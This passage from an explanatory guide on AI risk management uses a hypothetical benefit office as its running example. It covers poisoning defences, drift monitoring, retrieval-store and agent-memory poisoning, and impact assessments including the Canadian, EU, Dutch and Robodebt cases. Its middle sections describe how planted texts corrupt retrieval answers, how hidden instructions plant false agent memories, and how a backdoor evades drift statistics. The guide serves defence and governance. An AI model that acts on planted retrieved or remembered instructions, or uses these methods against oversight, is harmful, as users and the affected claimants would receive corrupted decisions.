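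After 35 insertions or deletions, the vote could be tied at 125 to 125. If ties count as "flag", the decision on the claim would stand, so it can withstand (160 − 90) / 2 = 35 changes. If ties count as "pass", it can withstand only 34. These limits hold however the attacker designs the records. If the file already contains planted claims, up to the same limit, removing them would not change the decision either.

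Editing a past claim counts as two changes, because the edited version has a new hash and may move to another part. Relabelling a claim counts as only one change if the office leaves the label out of the hash, because the claim then stays in the same part and can switch only one vote.

The proof requires that training each classifier on the same data always gives exactly the same result, so the office has to fix the order of the records and any random settings. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool the classifiers without any poisoned training data. The guarantee does not show that a decision is correct, and it is weaker for close votes. A claim flagged by 130 votes to 120 can withstand only five changes, or four if ties count as "pass".

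Accuracy suffers because each classifier learns from so little data. Levine and Feizi measured the cost on images of handwritten digits and on small photographs:

| Images | Parts | Training images per part | Accuracy of a single classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that at least half of the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
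| Photographs | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |

An ordinary classifier tested by Qi and colleagues was right about 92% of the time on the same photographs, though it used a different type of network. The digits are much easier to tell apart, so the vote did well even when each classifier had learned from only 50 images. Splitting the data into more parts allows more votes but makes each classifier worse, because each one learns from fewer images. For the photographs, going from 50 parts to 250 reduced both accuracy and protection.

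*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the method somewhat by using each record in several classifiers, so it can prove more protection. Further gains may be limited, since *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence. That argument depends on a conjecture, and on using the classifier that learns most efficiently from limited data.

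Fraud detection is probably harder than reading digits. If 2% of past claims are fraudulent, each of the office's classifiers would learn from only about 80 frauds. Unusual claimants would again be at a disadvantage. A type of household with 100 past claims would be missing from about two thirds of the parts, so most of the classifiers would vote on such households without having been trained on any. Hammoudeh and Lowd make a similar objection to certified defences in general. Neural networks can learn a rare case from one or two examples, and these defences prevent this by limiting the influence of each record. In some cases the defences caused up to ten times as many errors on clean data.

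The office could keep its ordinary classifier and use the vote of the 250 smaller ones as a check. If the ordinary classifier passes a claim that the smaller ones flag by a wide margin, a reviewer should look at it. The ordinary classifier would still have no guarantee, but a planted backdoor would also have to fool most of the smaller classifiers to avoid that review.

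## How is the data that reaches a running system checked?

A classifier in use scores new claims that may differ from anything in its training file. The benefit office's assistant answers from manuals that staff keep editing. An organisation therefore has to monitor incoming data as well as training data. Most of the changes it finds will not come from an attacker.

### Three kinds of change

Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, or in what that data implies. The data might change because rents rise or a new housing estate brings in younger tenants. Even if the claims look the same, the right decision can change. If a new law let tenants take in a lodger without losing benefit, an extra adult in the home would no longer suggest fraud, but the classifier would go on flagging it.

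A fault in an earlier step of data processing can look like drift. ASD's ACSC gives the example of a field whose unit changes from miles to kilometres. Every recorded distance would rise by 61% at once, even though the actual distances had not changed.

| What changed | Do checks on the inputs reveal it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Usually, if the change is large enough | Test the classifier on the new kinds of claim and retrain it if necessary |
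| What the inputs imply | Not if the claims look the same | Collect new outcomes, correct old labels and retrain |
| An earlier processing step | Usually | Repair the step and correct the affected records before retraining |

The remedies differ, so a wrong diagnosis can make things worse. If the office treated the change of unit as ordinary drift and simply retrained, its file would mix miles and kilometres.

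### Why true outcomes arrive too late

The most direct check is to compare the classifier's decisions with what turned out to be true. But if a fraud investigation takes six months, the classifier will process about 102,000 claims before the office knows the first results. Monthly retraining doesn't solve this, because the newest claims don't have reliable labels yet. Most unflagged claims never get a confirmed outcome, which also contributes to feedback loops.

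In hospitals too, a diagnosis can take months and paying experts to label images is expensive, as Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) note in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. Software can produce labels more cheaply, but drift may make those labels wrong too. Kore and colleagues suggest monitoring the inputs and paying for new labels when the inputs have changed. The benefit office could do the same by doubling its random reviews for a month after a drift alarm.

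### Measuring a shift

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of numbers, such as the sizes of this month's claims and of those in the training file. For every possible amount, software calculates the share of claims at or below it in each set. The test uses the largest gap between the two shares. If nothing has really changed, chance produces a gap larger than about

1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

only one time in twenty, where n and m are the numbers of claims in the two sets.

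With 17,000 new claims and 1,000,000 old ones, this limit is 1.05 percentage points. If 50% of the old claims and 48% of the new ones were below €400, the test would raise an alarm, although a shift this small would probably have little effect on decisions. For an office with only 100 new claims, the limit would be 13.6 points, and the test could miss a serious change.

The population stability index, a common measure in credit scoring, shows how large a shift is. Analysts divide the claims into brackets, called bins, and calculate

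PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e),

where e is the expected share of claims in a bin, a is the actual share, and Σ means adding up the results for all the bins. Each result is zero or positive, so shifts in different bins can't cancel out.

| Claim size | Expected share | Actual share | (a − e) ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €400 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.0535 |
| €400 to €800 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.0077 |
| Over €800 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.0405 |
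| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | About 0.10 |

By the rule of thumb in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026) sets the upper threshold at 0.2. The office's index has only just reached 0.1, although the share of claims in the lowest bracket has fallen by 15 percentage points.

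These thresholds are conventions that do not account for sample size. With ten bins and 100 new claims, chance alone would push the index above 0.1 about a third of the time. With 17,000 claims, chance would push it above 0.001 only about one time in twenty. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives standard errors for the index, which analysts can use to set a limit for their sample size. It also warns that one small bin can dominate the result. If a bin is empty in one set but not the other, the index is infinite, so the office should merge very rare brackets.

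### Drift in hospital images

Kore and colleagues tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario, Canada. A model checked the images for signs of 14 conditions, and the arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020 provided a real case of drift. The model's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, hardly changed. A detector that compared the images and the model's outputs with earlier ones flagged the drift, but with a delay.

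The team also created artificial drifts by changing the mix of patients. The detector flagged a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but flagged an increase in patients aged 65 and over only when it reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. With 4,000 images, the detector flagged a 40% increase in the proportion of men, but with 500 it flagged none of the increases tested. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

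The AUROC may have stayed steady because the drift did little harm, or because averaging masked the harm. In the artificial drifts, scores for individual conditions changed more than the averages did. The benefit office should therefore measure accuracy separately for different kinds of household. A drift alarm doesn't show whether decisions have become worse, so the office should treat it as a reason to investigate.

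A later study, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, used control charts, a factory monitoring tool that plots a regular measurement and raises an alarm when it leaves its normal range. The researchers simulated 60 days of monitoring with 100 images a day. They detected changes from adults' to children's chest X-rays and from one public image collection to another. These are large differences, so the results are less informative about subtle drift.

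### Does a sudden change mean an attack?

According to ASD's ACSC, gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic changes are more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want quick and significant effects.

The rule is useful for detecting crude attacks. If a gang filed 2,000 copies of one false claim over a weekend, the distribution of claim sizes would jump in a way that rising rents would never cause.

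But sudden changes often have innocent causes, including the agencies' own example of miles and kilometres. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks feeding tubes on X-rays. When the images suddenly came from another manufacturer's equipment, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a p-value below 0.001, compared with 0.41 without drift. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing has changed.)

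How often each cause occurs also matters. Suppose new forms, software updates and changes in the law cause five sudden shifts a year at the benefit office, and attacks cause one every ten years. Then only one sudden shift in 51 would be an attack.

The other half of the rule is riskier, because staff could use it to dismiss a patient attacker. In its guidance on AI memory, Microsoft (2026) warns that attackers can shape a system's behaviour gradually. A backdoor may not cause a visible shift at all. Suppose 250 of the office's 1,000,000 past claims move from the lowest bracket to the highest, while everything else matches the expected shares. The index is then

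0.00025 × ln(0.50/0.49975) + 0.00025 × ln(0.20025/0.20) ≈ 0.0000004.

This is less than 1/200,000 of the warning line. Even if all 250 were among one month's 17,000 claims, the index would be only about 0.0015. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap would be about 1.5 percentage points, which is enough to trigger an alarm, but many harmless changes are just as large.

An attacker could avoid that alarm too by claiming ordinary amounts and putting the trigger in another field, for example as an odd phrase in a letter. Monitoring the classifier's accuracy would not help either, since a backdoor can leave accuracy unchanged.

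The speed of a change helps the office decide how quickly to respond, but is less useful for identifying who caused it. To find the cause, staff could check whether the change began with a software update, whether every value changed by the same factor, and whether the affected claims all passed through one caseworker's account.

### Planted texts in a retrieval store

Drift statistics are even less useful for a retrieval store, where a single planted page can be enough to corrupt an answer. The assistant answers from the few texts that best match a question, so an attacker only has to get a false text into that small group, no matter how many genuine pages the store holds on other subjects.

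In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted five texts for each targeted question in a store of 2,681,468 texts. Each planted text had one part that matched the question, so that the search would find it, and another that led the model to the false answer. The language model gave the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time. The attack required no access to the stored texts and no queries to the model.

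*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack that uses even fewer texts, only one per question. At the benefit office, an employee could add a manual page titled "When can we release an emergency payment without proof of identity?" and wait for an accomplice to apply.

Filters that read retrieved texts can catch some attacks, but published results may overstate how well they work. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, point out that many tests use poisoned texts that begin with an exact copy of the target question. When they deleted the copied question, searches still found 93% of the poisoned texts, but the share of poisoned texts that one filter, RAGuard, missed rose from 19% to 76%.

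*RAGSentinel* (2026) points out that a filter judging only the text relies on evidence the attacker controls, because the attacker wrote the planted text. The office has more control over who can add a page and what the system records about where the page came from.

### Poisoned agent memory

Some agents have a memory, a store of notes kept between conversations. An attacker who plants a false note there has a more lasting effect than with an ordinary prompt injection. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), the security specialist David Kasabji explains that an assistant may act on the planted information weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker. The benefit office's assistant has no such memory, but its supplier could add one in an update.

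Ordinary businesses already attempt this. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies. Clicking a "Summarize with AI" button opened the user's own assistant with an instruction already filled in, typically to remember the company as a trusted source. The effect varied between assistants, and Microsoft does not report how many attempts succeeded.

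In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested a similar attack on six models. They hid instructions in documents such as news articles and legal filings to make an assistant store a false memory about its user. When the assistants managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of false memories about things such as preferences and beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. For memories designed to cause actions, the rates were 91.5% for GPT-5.5 and 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

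False memories had the most effect when a later task was on a related subject. A separate program that selected memories for the assistant retrieved 90% to 98% of the false memories for related tasks, but only 3% to 18% for unrelated ones. The full attack, from the document to the harmful action, succeeded in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model.

Telling a model not to store memories from outside documents helps, but attackers can adapt. On one model, Kimi K2.6, optimised instructions cut how often it stored false preferences and beliefs from 95.0% to 6.2%. When Pulipaka and colleagues redesigned the attack against this defence, the rate rose to 64.6%. *MemPoison* (2026) also reports that checks made when a memory is saved become much less effective when the poisoning is less direct.

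An organisation can also limit what the agent stores in memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) concludes that storing and retrieving memories freely improves performance on long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities. If the office's assistant had a memory, it could store an applicant's preferred language, but it should look up the bank account in the claim file every time.

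### Permissions, source labels and rollback

To protect its manuals, the office should let only a few named employees change them. The assistant should have no write access, because it reads documents from strangers. Software outside the model should enforce these limits, as with the office's payment rules.

Each page or memory also needs a source label that records who supplied it, when, and from which document. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists such provenance controls among the available defences, along with detailed access rules for retrieved texts. The office's search software could use the labels to keep an applicant's letter from appearing as a rule in the manual. Like signatures, labels offer less protection if someone steals an editor's account.

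A versioned store keeps old editions of the manuals, as the claims system does with corrected claims. The assistant searches only the current edition and records its number with each answer. If staff discover a false page, they can return to an earlier edition, which is called a rollback:

1. Pause automatic emergency payments and send the applications to caseworkers.
2. Switch the search to the last edition from before the false page appeared, and check that it is sound.
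3. Restore later changes after someone has verified them.
4. Use the log to find every answer and payment based on the affected editions.

The fourth step will probably take the longest. A rollback restores the manuals in minutes, but it doesn't recover money or help a tenant whom the assistant wrongly turned away. Staff also have to correct any affected claims before the claims enter the classifier's training data.

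Agent memory is harder to roll back because poisoned content can spread to other entries. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) placed a single poisoned text in an agent's first task and tracked it in each of five memory systems. With attacks tailored to each system, poisoned content reappeared in many later tasks. In 37% to 63% of these cases, depending on the system, at least some of it came from entries other than the original, so deleting the original entry would leave copies behind.

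The tailored attacks affected 9% to 46% of later tasks when the memory started empty and all the tasks were of one kind. In a harder test, with varied tasks and about 50 harmless conversations already in memory, they affected 0% to 5.3%. Even in that test, the attack on one system succeeded at least once in 45% of the runs.

The safest remedy is to restore a copy of the memory from before the poisoned text arrived, but this also deletes every legitimate memory stored since. The agent can keep more of those memories if each new entry carries the source labels of the entries it came from, because staff can then delete only the entries derived from the poisoned text.

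### Choosing thresholds that people will act on

A monitor is useful only if someone responds to its alarms. Suppose the office tests 40 fields every month and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm for each. Even if nothing changes, it will get two false alarms a month on average. If the fields are independent, 87% of months will have at least one. At that rate, staff are likely to start ignoring the alarms.

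The office could divide the 5% among the 40 fields, so that a false alarm occurs only about once in 20 months. The check would then be less sensitive, because the limit for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap would rise from 1.05 to about 1.5 percentage points. The gap in the month with 250 planted claims would be just below that limit.

Statistical limits also don't show whether a change matters. Before choosing its limits, the office could run the checks on the past three years of claims and compare the alarms with the problems it later found. It should set stricter limits where a mistake would do more harm. If the software can't read even one date on a claim, the claim should go to a caseworker at once, because the tenant could miss the rent. A slow rise in average claim size can wait for a monthly meeting.

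The threshold matters just as much for a filter on a retrieval store. Kumar and Sahaym found that 12 of 21 published evaluations gave no false-alarm rate for the threshold in use. In one of their own tests, they padded poisoned medical texts with shuffled words to match the length of clean ones. At its chosen threshold, their filter had missed none of the poisoned texts before the padding but missed 98.6% afterwards, although its AUROC was still 0.953. Resetting the threshold to allow 5% false alarms reduced the miss rate to 32.1%. A buyer should therefore ask for the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at the threshold the supplier will use, measured on documents like the buyer's own.

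## Who would be harmed if the system failed, and how badly?

An organisation needs to know whom its mistakes would hurt before it can set stricter limits where they would do more harm. It works this out and records the answer in an impact assessment.

### What an assessment covers

The main international guidance is the standard ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025. Its final draft, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), deals with effects on individuals, groups and whole societies, and applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI. For the benefit office's fraud classifier, the main topics might look like this:

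| Topic | What the office might write |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Choose claims for a reviewer to check |
| Data | 1,000,000 past claims, with labels that reflect only the fraud reviewers found |
| Deployment setting | One city, several languages, reviewers with little time |
| Affected parties | Claimants and their children; also landlords and reviewers |
| Benefits and harms | Less money lost to fraud; late payments to honest tenants |
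| Failures | A new date format traps eligible claims in review |
| Foreseeable misuse | Caseworkers treat a high score as proof of fraud |
| Measures | A time limit on reviews; payment continues if the limit passes |

In the draft, foreseeable misuse means a use that the developer did not intend but results from predictable behaviour by the system's intended users. A threat model could easily omit the misuse of a caseworker treating the score as proof, because the caseworker is neither an attacker nor a faulty component.

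ISO/IEC advises organisations to consider a new assessment when the system's purpose, data, performance or legal setting changes, and to complete it before they make the change. An organisation with many systems can use a short assessment to decide which ones need a full one.

### How many people, and how badly?

The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights define the severity of a harm by its scale (how grave it is for each person), its scope (how many people suffer it) and whether anyone can put it right.

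The office can use the classifier's error rates to estimate how many people would be harmed. Suppose 1% of the office's 200,000 claims a year are fraudulent, and the classifier flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Claims | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Honest | 198,000 | 9,900 |
| Total | 200,000 | 11,500 |

Of the 11,500 flagged claimants, 9,900 (86%) are honest. The office could truthfully call this classifier 95% accurate, but one that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate. If 2% of claims were fraudulent, 75% of flagged claimants would still be honest. With 1% fraud, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8% for half of the flagged claimants to be guilty.

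A flag does little harm if a reviewer clears it within a few days. The 11,500 flags come to about 960 a month, so reviewers who can check 1,000 a month will just keep up. If the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 6%, there would be about 1,120 flags a month, and the queue would grow by roughly 120 each month. After a year, a newly flagged tenant would wait about six weeks longer than before, and many tenants would miss at least one rent payment. The assessment should therefore trace how flags affect rent payments, because a one-point change in the error rate looks trivial in a technical report.

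With invented figures for what happens next, the office might describe the harms like this:

| Harm to an honest household | Gravity | Households a year | Can the office put it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment arrives a few days late | Low | 9,900 | Yes, by paying |
| Rent arrears | Serious | 200 | Mostly, if it also covers the landlord's charges |
| Eviction | Very serious | 10 | Rarely |

The office should start with the evictions because it can't undo them, even though ranking by numbers alone would put the late payments first. Multiplying the three columns into one score could push the evictions down the list again, as FMEA's priority numbers did.

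The assessment should give these figures for each type of household, because an overall rate can hide a group that bears far more than its share of the harm, as with the houseboat claims.

### How Canada scores a system

Canada's federal government turns such judgements into a number. Its departments must complete a questionnaire before they put into service a system that makes or supports administrative decisions about people. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning measures that reduce the risk. The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points:

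| Area | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Project | 22 |
| System | 17 |
| Algorithm | 15 |
| Decision | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 52 |
| Data | 55 |

The mitigation score has a maximum of 77. If a department gets at least 80% of those points, it deducts 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise the raw score stands. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels. The 2023 text of the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attaches duties to each level, including these:

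| Level | Score | Outside expert review | Who may take the final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | The Treasury Board |

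The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen senior-level accountability and testing, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, so some duties may now be stricter.

Suppose the benefit office were in Canada and its classifier had a raw score of 54%, which is level III. Strong mitigation would reduce the score to 0.54 × 0.85 = 45.9%, which is level II. A person would then no longer have to make the final decision, and the deputy head would no longer have to approve the system. Strong mitigation would also lower any other level III system with a raw score below about 59% to level II.

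There is a case for this rule, since a department that protects people well should face fewer formalities. But the department reports its own mitigation, and it gets the 15% deduction only if it scores at least 62 of the 77 points. A department just below that threshold has a strong incentive to answer one more question generously.

Two other features can make a harmful system look mild. The questions about impact carry only 52 of the 169 points, fewer than the questions about data. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question would get only 31% from them, which is level II. A real system that harmful would score points in other areas too, but it might still fall short of level IV. Departments are also instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. On a risk question, a department that has not investigated a danger therefore gets a lower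 score than one that has found it.

### A published assessment: employment insurance

Canada's employment insurance programme pays people who have lost their jobs. New information, such as a corrected record from an employer, often requires staff to recalculate a claim. Employment and Social Development Canada reports about 300,000 recalculations a year, with a surge to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic, in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system called Machine Learning Workload.

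The department trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department planned to close the cases where the model predicted no change, so that officers could spend their time on the rest.

The system scored 30 impact points and 29 mitigation points, which put it in level I. An earlier version of the Treasury Board's tool, from about the time the department released the assessment in April 2024, had a maximum of 126 impact points. On that scale, 30 points is 23.8%. Three more points would have raised the score to 26.2% and put the system in level II, which requires an outside expert's review and a notice to claimants.

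Several answers that earned no points are debatable. The department answered "no" when asked whether the clients were particularly vulnerable and whether the stakes were very high, although the clients are people who have lost their jobs. It saw no trade-offs between their interests and the programme's. It explained why the effects on rights and on equality would be small by pasting the same passage about reducing the backlog that it had used to describe the system's benefits. It also stated that the system would connect to other IT systems, but later claimed a mitigation point by saying that the information stayed in a closed system with no such connections.

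According to the department, the worst case is that the model classifies someone entitled to a higher benefit as "no change". The department also says the model correctly identifies claims with no change 90% of the time. If this means that one in ten closures is wrong, closing 100,000 cases would result in 10,000 mistakes. The assessment does not estimate how many of those people would be underpaid, or by how much.

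As safeguards, the department's staff check random closed claims by hand, and an officer recalculates any claim a client asks about. But level I requires no notice, so a claimant may have no reason to ask. The harm is reversible in principle, as the department says, but only if someone notices it.

The form doesn't contain the evidence needed to decide whether the system is harmful. It may well get money to underpaid people sooner by clearing the cases that don't matter.

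### The fundamental rights assessment in EU law

The benefit office is in the EU, where *Article 27* of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The office is a public body, and its classifier affects who receives an essential benefit, so the duty would very probably apply.

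The assessment has six parts:

1. The process in which the deployer will use the system
2. How long and how often it will use the system
3. The kinds of people and groups likely to be affected
4. The specific risks of harm to them
5. How people will oversee the system
6. What the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

The deployer must then send the results to the national authority that supervises the market for AI systems, and keep the information up to date, according to the text reproduced by SpringLex (2024).

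EU data protection law already requires a data protection impact assessment when the use of personal data is likely to create a high risk. This overlaps with a fundamental rights assessment but has a different subject. For the classifier, a data protection assessment would cover why the office needs each claimant's income and who can see it. A fundamental rights assessment also has to cover a tenant who loses her home because of a flag, even if the office handled her data perfectly.

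In the original text, the fundamental rights assessment had to "complement" the earlier data protection assessment. Amendments the EU adopted in 2026 let the deployer refer to the relevant sections of its data protection assessment or copy them in. Under the new timetable, the duty to assess fundamental rights applies to systems like the office's from 2 December 2027. The amendments also require the EU's AI Office to produce a template, possibly as an automated tool, with room for references to the data protection assessment.

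In *Rewriting the rules of AI*, Fazlioglu of the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, describes the change as one of several "greater allowances" for deployers. The digital rights network EDRi opposed the whole package, arguing in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that it weakens the Act and normalises reopening hard-won protections. The amended wording of Article 27 seems a modest change, since describing the same database twice helps nobody. The danger is that an office will fill the new form with references to a document about data and leave out the evictions.

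### What would an assessment have caught?

Two scandals in benefit administration show how severe the harm can be, and how far a good assessment might have helped.

#### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee published its findings in *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The authorities have since recognised more than 30,000 parents as victims.

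The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority had processed applicants' nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way. Among other uses, the tax authority made nationality an indicator in a system that automatically flagged applications as risky. In 2018 it still held dual nationality records for about 1.4 million people, although it no longer needed them.

An assessment would probably have caught the use of nationality, because assessors have to list the data and explain why the system needs it. Canada's tool, for instance, covers how an algorithm uses protected characteristics.

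Another cause of the large debts was a strict reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until 2019. Under that reading, a parent who could not prove a small part of her childcare costs could lose the entire year's benefit. Assessors who studied only the model would have missed this, but they would have found it by asking what happens to a parent after the model flags her and whether she could recover from it.

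#### Robodebt in Australia

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used a method that became known as Robodebt to claim welfare debts. It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights, but benefits depended on what the person had earned in each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and spent the second half unemployed and on benefits. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she truthfully reported no income. The system would calculate a debt, and she would have to find old payslips to disprove it.

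A Federal Court judge approved a settlement in 2021 and put the unlawful claims at no less than A$1.76 billion, against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A royal commission that reported in 2023 heard from the families of people who had taken their own lives.

Robodebt used no machine learning, so an organisation that assessed only "AI" might have exempted it. Canada's directive avoids this gap by covering any system, tool or statistical model used for an administrative decision. Assessors could have found Robodebt's fault with a few test cases, since it would have calculated a false debt for anyone with seasonal or casual work.

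They would also have had to state the legal basis. But the royal commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan did not fit the law, and the scheme went ahead anyway. Officials who could set aside legal advice could also have stated in an assessment that the scheme was lawful. An assessment would have helped only if someone outside the responsible departments had been able to read it and stop the scheme.

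### Do assessments change anything?

It is hard to know even how many Canadian departments comply. *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, published in The Conversation, counted only 18 published assessments five years after the directive began. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, notes that assessments are supposed to be on the government's open portal "and some are".

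Canada released a register of federal AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. About 39% of the systems, or roughly 160, were in production. That is far more than 18, but the two numbers do not give a compliance rate. Departments use 86% of the registered systems internally, and many of those, such as tools for summarising documents, make no decisions about anyone and need no assessment.

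The register also has little information about how people might be harmed. Nearly a quarter of entries don't specify the system's data, and few explain how staff learn to recognise its mistakes. Das and colleagues warn that registers like this can turn accountability into "performative compliance", in which the public can see that a system exists but has no way to challenge it. They studied what departments wrote, so their results don't show how well the systems work.

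New York City has tried a related idea, mandatory audits. Its Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. Few employers appear to do so. In *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months covered in PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, investigators checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, so a missing audit does not prove a violation.

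Enforcement has done little to settle the question. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the city's enforcement department had missed. The department had found one. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A State Comptroller newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. An employer that publishes a poor audit therefore runs a greater risk than one that publishes nothing.

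In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, 38 students filled in impact assessment forms from Canada, the US government or Microsoft for imagined AI systems. This changed how some of them saw the risks, though they also doubted whether the forms would help to foresee or prevent much harm. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) tested a short summary of an assessment on 235 people, including developers, compliance experts and members of the public. The summary helped both experts and lay readers, which is a good reason to publish something shorter than Canada's 20-page results.

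The evidence from Canada and New York is about whether organisations produce the documents, and these two experiments are about what people understand. Neither shows whether assessments reduce the number of people harmed. To find that out, researchers would have to compare similar systems with and without an assessment and count the wrongful refusals or late payments in each. The strongest support for assessments is still the argument from cases like the Dutch one, where a few obvious questions would have exposed the problem.

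### Keeping self-assessment from becoming paperwork

Critics argue that organisations that assess themselves will write whatever lets the project continue. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats a warning that without a commitment to underlying principles, an assessment can become "a mere procedural tool", open to interests that work against its purpose. The pasted answers in the employment insurance assessment fit this description.

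One response is to publish the assessments. Anyone can see those pasted answers because the department had to release them, and a journalist or a lawyer for claimants could use them. In the EU, the national authority receives the full assessment, but the original AI Act requires public bodies to enter only a summary in a public database. Publication works less well when nobody checks for missing documents, as in New York.

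Outside review can correct answers that are too generous, and in January 2025 Canada issued guidance on how to conduct it. But the department's own score determines whether a review is required. If the department underestimates the harm and its score falls in level I, no expert has to check its answers. It would be better for an outsider to check a random sample of level I assessments, just as the benefit office reviews some unflagged claims.

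The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* summarises a consultation on the directive in which respondents asked for ways for the public to participate and for open data on compliance. The scoring has moved slightly towards public participation, with consultation now worth 10 of 77 mitigation points, up from 2 of 46. But a department can still get the other 67 points, or 87%, without consulting anyone, which is enough to earn the full 15% deduction.

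Participation would also give the benefit office facts it may lack. Its analysts may assume that a two-week review is harmless, while a debt adviser may know that the city's largest landlord starts eviction proceedings after one missed payment. The office should hear this before it chooses the classifier's threshold, when it can still accept missing some fraud in return for fewer false alarms. It should pay tenants and advisers for their time, and publish any objection it rejects with the reason for rejecting it.

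## What could a failure cost the organisation?

An impact assessment focuses on the people a system affects. The organisation also needs to know how a failure would disrupt its own work and what it would cost, because that determines how fast it must recover and how much it is worth spending on prevention.

### Business impact analysis

Managers use a business impact analysis to work out which activities depend on a system and what happens to them when it fails. NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010) divides the analysis into three steps. Managers first identify the activities that the system supports and how long each can stop. They then list what each activity needs in order to resume, such as staff, software and data. Finally, they decide what to restore first.

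The guide uses three limits:

- **Maximum tolerable downtime** is the longest interruption of an activity that the organisation is willing to accept.
- **Recovery time objective** is the longest that one part of the system, such as a server, can stay unavailable. It has to be short enough to keep the activity within its tolerable downtime.
- **Recovery point objective** is the moment before the failure to which the organisation must be able to recover its data. With a nightly backup, it can lose up to a day's work.

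The benefit office might set its limits like this:

| Activity | Tolerable downtime | Tolerable data loss | Can staff do it by hand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency payments | 4 hours | None, because a lost record could lead to a second payment | Yes, but slowly |
| Answering applicants' questions | 3 days | One day of conversations | Yes, by telephone |
| Choosing claims for fraud review | 1 month | One day of scores, which the office can recalculate | Only badly |

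The last row may look surprising because the classifier handles every claim, but every tenant would still get paid on time without its flags. At the error rates assumed for the impact assessment, those flags lead reviewers to about 133 frauds a month. If the reviewers chose 1,000 claims at random instead, they would find about 10, and the missed frauds would be expensive.

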